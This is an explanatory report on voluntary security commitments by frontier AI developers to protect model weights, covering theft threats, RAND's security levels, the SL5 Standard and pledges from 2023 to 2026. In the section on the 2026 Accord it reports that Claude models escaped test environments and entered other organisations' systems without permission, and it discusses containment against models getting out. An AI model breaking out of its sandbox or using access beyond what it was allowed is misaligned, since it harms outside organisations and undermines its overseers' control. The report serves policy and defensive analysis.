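# Voluntary shared security minimums for frontier AI developers

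## Model weights, theft and the idea of a shared minimum

A shared security minimum, or security floor, is a level of protection against theft that several AI companies promise to meet or exceed. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day, and they promise mainly to protect the models themselves. No law requires them to make such promises, but they have made several since July 2023, when seven companies gave the White House a set of commitments on safety and security. Protection takes resources, mostly time, so a company that does less than its rivals can pull ahead of them. The central question is whether companies will keep to a voluntary minimum despite that incentive.

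### What the weights are

A large AI model is a structure of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the structure and repeatedly nudge the numbers until the outputs become useful. The final numbers are the model weights. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who research how to protect weights, described them in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* as "a very, very long series of numbers" that represents everything the model has learned.

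The file containing a model's weights is small for something so valuable. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, which would fit on one large consumer hard drive. Developers mostly keep these files in data centres full of specialised chips. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI data centres, says in her talk *Security* that copies are sometimes also kept on researchers' own machines and laptops.

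In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND explains why a thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what the developer paid for. Producing the weights takes a vast amount of computing power, a great deal of data and many improvements in training methods. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To use the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the layout of the operations that the weights plug into, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750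 words. At that price, GPT-4's reported training bill would pay for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output.

A thief who takes the weights does not get the training data, the code or the engineers' know-how, all of which matter for building the next model. But know-how is very hard to guard, because an engineer can memorise an architecture and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Weights are too large to memorise, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly, since staff and customers can send questions to a model without access to the file. Brundage points out that a developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the data centre. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take more than three weeks to copy out, which leaves some time to notice the theft. This is why Brundage and RAND both single out the weights for protection, and it is a large part of why a minimum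 for weight security looks feasible.

### Who might want them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a list of the thieves it expects its security to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that target many organisations. Anthropic left out states that use purpose-built methods against a single target, and wrote that it expected to need a higher standard against them later.

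In October 2026 a financially motivated gang broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and took billing records and access credentials. Intruders got in again later that month through one of its cloud suppliers and reached datasets and other AI-related data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions no stolen frontier weights but describes a growing black market in access to AI models, in which gangs hijack a company's account, resell access to it and leave the victim with a bill of as much as $1 million in some cases. A gang with its own copy of a frontier model could sell access without depending on hijacked accounts, which it could lose.

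In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) warned that six China-based AI firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The method was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation does not involve stealing the weights, but its use here shows how much effort rivals will put into copying. Brundage expects that a distilled imitation will sometimes fall short and that an attacker will then still want the weights themselves.

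Insiders already have access to a company's systems. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who broadly agreed that employees are a significant source of risk. An employee may act on a grievance, or an outsider may bribe or blackmail an employee or get their own candidate hired.

States are the hardest attackers to stop. Their agencies collect software flaws that nobody else knows about and reuse them, so each further target takes little extra effort. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could use the products then on the market to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

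The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of weight theft up to December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. The two findings are compatible if leaks are not counted as thefts. Neither is very reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original intact and the owner may never discover the theft. RAND adds that most intrusions by the best-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years.

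### Why one developer's security concerns everyone else

A stolen model can harm people who have nothing to do with the company it was stolen from, so the theft of model weights is not only the owner's problem.

Developers limit what their models will do by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. The refusals are stored in the weights, but a modest amount of further training can undo them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief has none of the reputational, legal or commercial reasons that push a company to deploy its models safely. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. A developer can fix a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers for every user at once, but it can't fix a copy on someone else's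 hardware, which could be in any country.

The public benefit of one developer's security also depends on how well other developers protect their weights. If two developers have models of about equal ability and one guards its weights far better, a thief who wants that ability and does not care whose model it is will target the other. The assumption of near-equality is realistic. Brundage (2025) judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main line of development. Google DeepMind (2025) called this dependence a "collective-action problem" and wrote that the social value of any one developer's security measures falls significantly if others do not adopt them too. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* makes the same point about certain mitigations. The argument suits a company that does not want to pay for security alone, but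 it holds regardless of who makes it.

A developer that protects its weights still protects its own investment, even if its rivals' security is weak. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a staff member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also argues that even imperfect security helps, because it reduces the number of parties able to steal a given model. A major state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists, whereas a criminal gang may sell it on.

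### What protection costs

Some of the cost is the money developers have to spend on security staff, hardware and guarding buildings. At the high end, RAND expects them to rethink how they build data centres and to keep the weights on a network with almost no connection to the outside world. Companies that spend hundreds of millions on a single model can probably afford this.

Brundage argues that the larger drawback is delay. Restricting access to the weights reduces the number of employees who can contribute, and barring teams from discussing their methods with each other means fewer people spot mistakes. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* lists in more detail what researchers under strict security would face: waiting for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool, limits on how much data an experiment may export (in case the data reveals something about the weights),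 little or no use of the newest models as research assistants, and less news of what other teams have found. The post also suggests that safety research may suffer more than other research, because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available.

Experts disagree about how large the delay would be. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer sharply cuts the number of people with access, for example to a few dozen at most. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Well-designed software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them would ease the conflict. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want standards for the strictest protection to be "productivity-optimised" from the start.

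Strong security also takes years to build. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that a developer needs about one year to be able to hold off moderately sophisticated attackers and two to three years for highly sophisticated ones. Against the best-funded states they allow at least five years, with help from national security agencies. They also observe that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit goes increasingly to society and not to the company that pays. (Some of these researchers work for a firm that sells security testing to AI developers, as they disclose, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.)

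Brundage's example of a slowdown no company could accept is strict security that halves a developer's speed. A developer with a three-month lead would then lose half a month of it every month, and its nearest rival would catch up after six months. With a 10 percent slowdown, the same lead would last two and a half years. Brundage thinks most single measures cause little delay but doing everything at once would be ruinous, so companies tighten security bit by bit and stop at the slowdown they think they can accept. A serious theft would also slow a company down, but that delay is uncertain and in the future, and the company may avoid it entirely if the public never hears of the theft.

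The basic case for a shared minimum is that no developer would lose its competitive position if all of them accepted the same slowdown. Gekker and colleagues make a version of this argument when they propose that regulation set baseline requirements for all developers to level the playing field. The argument holds only if rivals do slow down, and whether a developer should expect that is a question for game theory.

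### Four questions about any minimum

Companies can announce a shared commitment to security without agreeing on much. The answers to four questions show how much they have agreed on.

1. Who is bound? A pledge covers its signatories. Developers that did not sign, the outsiders, can train equally capable models and guard them as they like.
2. What level is required? An answer might be a list of measures, or the kind of attacker the defences should stop, which is how RAND defines its five security levels. RAND warns that without some common yardstick, organisations can reach wildly different ideas of what good security takes.
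3. How does anyone check compliance? A company may report on itself or let outsiders in to test its defences. Checking is awkward here because a developer cannot responsibly publish the details of its own security.
4. What follows a breach? (A breach of the promise, that is, which need not involve a break-in.) The other signatories might expel the company or publicise the lapse, or consider themselves released from their own promises. It is also possible that nothing happens.

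Suppose six households share the front door of an apartment building, and after a burglary they all sign a pledge to keep the building secure. The pledge makes clear who has promised, but not whether pulling the door shut is enough or whether the last person in at night must lock it. Nobody is responsible for checking the door, and there is no penalty for the second-floor household that wedges it open whenever it expects a delivery. That household can sincerely say it has kept its word because it always removes the wedge afterwards, but its neighbours share the risk without getting the convenience.

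A thief who breaks into one AI developer gets no closer to another developer's weights, but all the developers and the public are exposed to whatever the thief does next. Developers that make the same security promise can also share its gaps. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien named all seven companies behind the 2023 commitments, but they found many details still undecided and doubted how much force the promises would have without legislation.

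### What could count as evidence

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a developer keeps to a security minimum, so most of the evidence is indirect. The easiest evidence to get is the text of the pledges and of the companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found weight security in the policies of 11 developers. This shows that these companies consider it worth writing about, but reveals very little about their actual defences. Audits of companies' disclosures are more informative, as are changes in a company's policy after a rival has adopted a lower standard. Game theory can show under which conditions a promise would hold between self-interested developers, and laboratory experiments show how people play such games, usually for small sums.

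Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and payment card companies have tried voluntary standards for longer than AI developers have, long enough to examine the results. Of these, only the card companies were mainly protecting something a thief can copy without removing it. The value of a minimum also depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The better these models are, the less a thief gains by stealing a guarded one, and the less a minimum protects.

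## Security levels as a common measure

A developer that promises to guard its model weights "appropriately" hasn't promised anything definite. The five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, SL1 to SL5, could make such promises comparable. Developers could name one level as their shared minimum, and some already refer to the levels in their own policies. Whether a level would work as a shared minimum depends on how RAND built the scale.

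### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND began by listing 38 ways to steal a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors. Fifteen are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or finding an unprotected copy. Seven require physical access, ranging from planting a small device to a military takeover of the site. Five target people, for example through bribery or extortion. The rest involve suppliers, eavesdropping or weaknesses specific to AI systems.

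Most of these attacks have real precedents, some of them mundane. Thieves reached the financial information of 110 million Target customers through the retailer's heating and ventilation system. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had come out.

RAND then asked who could carry out each attack. Its five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, combine an attacker's money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one scale. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency might run OC4 operations routinely and OC5 operations only rarely. For each attack and each class, experts rated a single operation's likelihood of success against an average technology company from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high).

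The level assigned to each defence depended largely on these estimates. If only the two strongest classes of attacker can realistically carry out an attack, the defence against it first appears at SL4 or SL5. Eight of the 38 attacks fall into this group, and a company that thinks only about criminals could overlook all of them.

### The five levels

Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for stopping that level's attacker. The lists are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also taken every measure on the lists for SL1 and SL2.

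**SL1** should stop amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and people who attack targets at random. The developer requires multi-factor authentication for staff logins, records who has used sensitive data, and gives new employees basic security training. Modern cloud providers supply much of this.

**SL2** should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort. To meet it, a developer keeps weights only on servers, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and brings in outside reviewers. A developer with copies on researchers' laptops, as Thiergart described, would fall short of SL2. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

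**SL3** should stop criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The developer also sets traps for intruders, and it pays an elite outside team to attack its systems and gives that team access to their design and code. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

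**SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable countries can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. The developer uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the weight store. It also uses confidential computing, which shields data from the rest of the machine while a chip processes it. It vets its investors and occasionally tests the integrity of its employees.

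**SL5** concerns the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Weights that are not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable sources, and it protects its executives and any staff who handle sensitive material. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, writing that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers, whereas a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" them.

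### One safeguard at three levels

At SL2, a researcher who wants to adjust a model slightly for an experiment logs in with a physical security key and works on a company server. The company logs what she does and tracks copies of the weights on its network. If she copies the weights somewhere she shouldn't, the company relies mainly on detecting the copy.

At SL3, employees run jobs through an interface that lets them use the model weights without reading them out. Sensitive requests may need a second person's approval, and staff and automated systems watch for unusual activity. The developer keeps the weights in one centrally managed store, on machines reserved for them.

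At SL4, RAND assumes that the attacker may have taken over the interface, so software no longer counts as sufficient protection at critical points. The developer isolates the store and has a hardware device cap the rate at which data can leave it, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise the cap. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

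RAND also recommends more independent layers of security at higher levels, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a capable attacker will get through some of them.

### The SL5 Standard

Engineers need more detail than short labels like "extreme isolation of weight storage" to know what to build. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to supply that detail for the top level. Its contributors include security staff from frontier developers. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of its standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds stricter instructions underneath. For instance, the catalogue's control on data theft requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving and to test its defences as often as it sees fit. The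 overlay also requires hardware to limit outgoing data so tightly that stealing the weights would take impractically long.

Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay makes it easy to see what SL5 adds. The draft covers about forty controls and is deliberately incomplete. It begins with the controls that take longest to put in place, mostly those for facilities, hardware and staff. A developer cannot quickly turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded building with double-door entry chambers. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, so a developer that wants those features has to ask years in advance. It also takes time to build a vetting programme for the people who may enter the most sensitive areas, which they must always do in pairs.

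The Task Force wants developers to have the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to operate at that level now. A pledge could therefore commit developers to paying for preparation early, while letting them postpone the working restrictions that would slow their research. The draft doesn't resolve some large problems, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

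### Levels for know-how

The original levels cover only weights, not the know-how behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to that know-how, which is valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, splitting up information so that few people or machines hold all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly consist of good ordinary practice. At ISL3 a developer formally classifies its information and runs a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5 it may have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations.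 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper than it is for weights at the same level.

In their view, a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. A claim to be "at level 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which of the two it covers. If a minimum covered only weights, every developer could meet it while their best ideas leaked through conversations at conferences.

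### An attacker stopped or a list completed

RAND defines a security level by whether the attacker fails, but a developer can only carry out the list of measures. A developer could complete the whole SL3 list and still lose its weights to a gang that finds a forgotten copy on an old server. Another might skip several items and still reach SL3 because it designed its systems differently. RAND acknowledged that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and said they should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them.

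The public cares about the result, but hardly anyone can observe it, since a theft may go undetected. Even a detected theft wouldn't prove that a developer had fallen short of SL4, which means stopping only *most* standard state operations. So in practice, a shared minimum would have to rest mainly on the list.

The list is better for showing that a developer falls short of a security level than for proving that it meets one. RAND suggests using a benchmark to see whether a developer consistently falls below what experts expect at that level. A strong result in one area, such as software security, can't make up for a weak one elsewhere, because an attacker could still reach the weights by another route, such as bribing an administrator.

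RAND applies its levels to systems, so a company could also claim a level for only part of its operations. RAND considers five settings in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that customers run on their own premises. A company could truthfully say that its training cluster meets SL3 while its research servers meet only SL2. A thief would target the research servers, so a minimum has to cover every copy of the weights.

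RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A pledge to meet SL2 or SL3 could therefore draw on a near-consensus among experts, but a pledge to meet SL4, the first level that should stop states, could not.

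### Who certifies a level

RAND has defined the security levels and listed measures for each, but it has not named a body to award the levels, so a company can announce that it has reached SL3 without showing proof. The lists include outside reviews from SL2 upwards, but a review that a company commissions and keeps to itself gives its rivals no assurance.

Some items would be fairly easy for an outside auditor to check because they refer to public standards. RAND ties SL1 through SL4 to successive grades of a model published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA for "zero trust" networks, in which no user or device gets access merely by being inside the network. The SL4 list also includes compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Other items have no clear threshold. RAND calls for "general increased capacity" in the security team at SL3, and again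 at SL4, without saying how much. Auditors could also disagree about whether two layers of defence are independent.

The SL5 Standard is much more exact about engineering, but not about certification. For the physical sites, Thiergart and colleagues adapted the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets and made the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. The company also decides which of its models need SL5 protection and fills in any values the draft leaves blank. That is reasonable for an organisation trying to protect itself, but if competitors based a promise to each other on the standard, each would judge its own compliance.

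### When a skilled attack costs $168

RAND's experts judged what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND noted that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. AI has since changed what is feasible in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network called Zero Energy in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had not planted any way into that network, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to beat it in every attempt.

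The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive wrote that they had expected the network to hold for much longer.

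None of this shows that a model has defeated any of RAND's security levels. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that a setup error gave it a head start, and that no security team was watching. RAND's list includes constantly available security staff at SL2, so the simulation lacked a protection that even a modestly secured developer should have. Results on real software and hardware are also less one-sided. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that the model solved 39 percent of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any "Elite" ones.

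Still, the $168 price matters because the scale ranks attackers partly by money and manpower, and a hobbyist can afford it. The draft SL5 Standard equates a top-priority state operation with 1,000 people spending years and up to $1 billion. RAND asked for four layers of defence at SL4 partly because states stockpile undisclosed software flaws, known as zero-days. One way a model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking ability is to be able to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch, and Constantin reports that the institute's results support it. If criminals get unrestricted use of such a model, an OC3 attacker gains one of the abilities that used to distinguish OC4 attackers.

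They may not have to wait long. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models in hacking skill by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap, which The Decoder puts at about four months, but the institute cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps. So far, criminals seem to be using AI to carry out familiar attacks faster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. That favours developers who have properly completed the lower lists over those who left gaps.

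The change is also uneven across RAND's 38 attacks. AI most directly makes the fifteen hacking methods cheaper. It helps much less with getting past a guard or reading signals that leak from a shielded room, so defences against those attacks should stay useful longer than software defences.

Whether developers still meet a level then depends on how their pledge defines it. Suppose two developers completed the SL3 list in 2024 and have changed nothing since. If SL3 means stopping today's criminal gangs, they may have fallen below it without doing anything wrong. If it means the 2024 list, they still comply, but their promise now protects the public less. The second definition is easier to check, so pledges are more likely to use it, but the list then needs regular revision to keep up with attackers. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an institute's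 February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task AI can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A committee that met once a year would fall behind, and it would have to ask signatories to accept new costs with every revision.

Cheap AI attacks could make it easier to compare developers' security. Developers could agree to let the same model attack each of their networks, from the same starting position and with its safeguards off, and compare how far it gets. This would test how well their defenses work instead of checking them against a list, and repeating it with each new model would keep the test up to date. It would cost much less than hiring an elite human team. But it would not test defenses against bribed employees or burglars, and the developers would still have to agree on who runs the test and who sees the results.

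## What developers have promised governments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House under the headings of safety, security and trust. The third is about model weights, and later pledges have reused much of its wording. The others include testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated images.

### The 2023 promise on weights

The third promise in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* is to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under this promise, each company will treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

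The text limits access to the weights by job function, but each company decides which jobs require access. A developer could give access to its whole research staff and say that research requires it. The insider programme has to be "consistent with" the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those poorly may also protect its weights poorly. The text doesn't define an appropriately secure environment or specify which attackers it should keep out.

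A developer would still clearly break the promise if it had no insider programme or let any employee copy the weights to a laptop. The companies promised an insider programme, which RAND's SL2 does not require, but they didn't say how capable an insider it should catch. RAND had not yet published its levels when the companies made the promise, so they had no common scale to cite.

The stated aim of the secure environment is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", so companies can still choose to publish their weights. Meta, one of the seven, had published the weights of its Llama 2 model earlier the same week.

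### Which models count

A scope clause further limits the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promise therefore did not cover GPT-4's weights, which were probably among the most valuable in the world at the time.

It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the present. If the threshold is fixed at July 2023, every new frontier model now easily exceeds it, but if it moves, the promise protects very little. For example, if one developer had released the strongest model in the world and a rival was finishing one almost as good, the rival's weights would fall outside the promise, even though they would be nearly as valuable to a thief. The list of named models suggests a fixed threshold, but a company that preferred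 a moving one could find support for it in the text.

In September 2023 eight more companies signed a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The paragraph on weights is identical, but the scope clause now covers models more powerful than the best one made by "the company making the commitment". This was a real improvement. Most of the newcomers were well behind the frontier, and the July wording would have bound them to nothing on weights until they beat GPT-4. Under the September wording, a company's next best model counts however it compares with anyone else's. (Here the bar has to stay at the date of signing. Otherwise a finished model would become the company's most advanced one, and no model is more powerful than itself.)

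Both versions exclude the best model a company already had when it signed. The word "overall" also excludes specialised models that are weaker in general but dangerous in one field, such as pathogen design. Neither version covers research know-how unless a company already protects it as a trade secret.

### Who signed, and for how long

Companies joined in three rounds:

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records.
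- **September 2023:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
- **July 2024:** Apple.

The companies "intend" their promises to the Biden administration to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. This fits the administration's description of the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. But the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that a law in California or the European Union has already released it, while a stricter reader could insist on a federal law, in which case the promises might last indefinitely. The promises have no expiry date, but the administration that collected them left office in January 2025, and it is hard to say who in government would now take up a complaint.

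Neither version assigns anyone to check how companies protect their weights, or sets out what happens if a company fails to meet its commitments. The sixth commitment requires public reports on major new models, but those reports cover safety tests, limitations and effects on society. The fourth requires companies to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems, with unsafe behaviour as the example. Anyone scoring a company's compliance on weights has to rely on what it chooses to publish.

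The second commitment, in which the companies promised to establish or join a forum where they could "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards", may matter more for a shared minimum than the third. Four of the first seven companies announced such a forum, the Frontier Model Forum, within a week. The governments obtained a promise to protect weights but left the companies to agree among themselves on how strong that protection should be.

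### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its sixth action repeats the White House phrases about a secure environment and trade secrets, and also covers physical security, algorithms, servers and datasets. It calls for developers to fix vulnerabilities and review their defences regularly. No clause limits the action to models beyond the current frontier.

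The G7 code does not set a level of security. Under the code, security should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", which a company could say of almost any arrangement it had thought about. The G7 called on organisations to follow the code but did not collect signatures, so nobody is bound in the way the White House signatories are. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a voluntary scheme that provides a limited check. Developers report how they apply the code in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

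The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, so the pledge reached well beyond the White House list. It defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, so it also covers the most advanced existing models, which the July 2023 scope clause left out.

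Taken alone, the Seoul text's passage on model weights is a step back from the White House promise. It repeats the promise's heading word for word, in a list of current best practices, but omits the four duties under that heading.

Under the Seoul text, each company promises to decide which risks from its models would be intolerable, set thresholds for them, and publish a framework explaining how it will stay below those thresholds. The measures in the framework should include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". If the company cannot keep a risk below its threshold, it promises not to develop or deploy the model.

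The Seoul commitments attach a heavier consequence to weak security than any other pledge from these years. If a company decided that a model able to guide amateurs through making a biological weapon would be intolerable in the hands of criminals, and then found that its own security would not stop a competent criminal gang, it would have to improve its security or hold the model back. But the company sets the threshold, judges its own defences and enforces the commitment itself, so two companies with the same model and the same defences could reach opposite conclusions and both keep their word.

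The Seoul commitments therefore added a way for each company to choose its own security level, but set no common level. They also added publication of each company's framework, which is a partial check. METR counted 11 developers whose policies address weight security, which suggests that writing such frameworks has become normal. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and details of weight security fit that exception well. They should then share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate". They may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

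### A framework nobody could read

The next American effort was less open. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to try to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not make the rules public and that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

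On 9 September a group of advocates wrote to President Trump asking for the framework's release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems, and argues that the rules should be public and their development transparent. (ARI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group for AI policy.)

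Developers have to keep the details of their defences secret, but they have much less reason to hide the standard those defences should meet, since criminal gangs gain little from knowing that a developer aims to stop them. Secrecy also weakens a framework as a shared minimum, because a developer that has not seen the rules can't tell what its rivals have agreed to and so has no reason to count on their restraint. In September 2026 the public could not tell whether the framework covered model weights.

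### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories in 2023, did not sign the new document.

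The Accord fits on a page, with a second page for signatures. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems or getting access to them in unintended ways.
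2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers mentions model weights, theft or insiders. Only the word "cybersecurity" might cover them. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording in which the controls are meant to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", with cybersecurity as one of the areas to monitor. The natural reading is that a company should know how good its model is at hacking, which is different from protecting the model from hackers.

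In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the Accord's language about hacking to a series of recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Accord addresses the companies' and the government's worry about models getting out.

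Taken literally, the Accord addresses weight theft only when a signatory's own model carries it out. If one company's model broke into another's network during a test and copied its weights, the first company would have failed to stop its model from hacking. The second company would not have broken any promise in the four layers, even though its weak defences let the model in.

Some measures for containing a model also protect its weights. For example, a test environment with no route to the internet makes it harder for the model to get out and for anyone to copy the weights inside. A developer that carries out the Accord carefully may therefore also improve its weight security. However, this would not help much against insiders or protect copies of the weights not covered by the new controls.

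The requirement for an outside auditor goes beyond both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul text, and it would be valuable if it extended to weights. But the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a badly designed control could pass the audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for following up the Accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and the defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report problems (Stan 2026, *Super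 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

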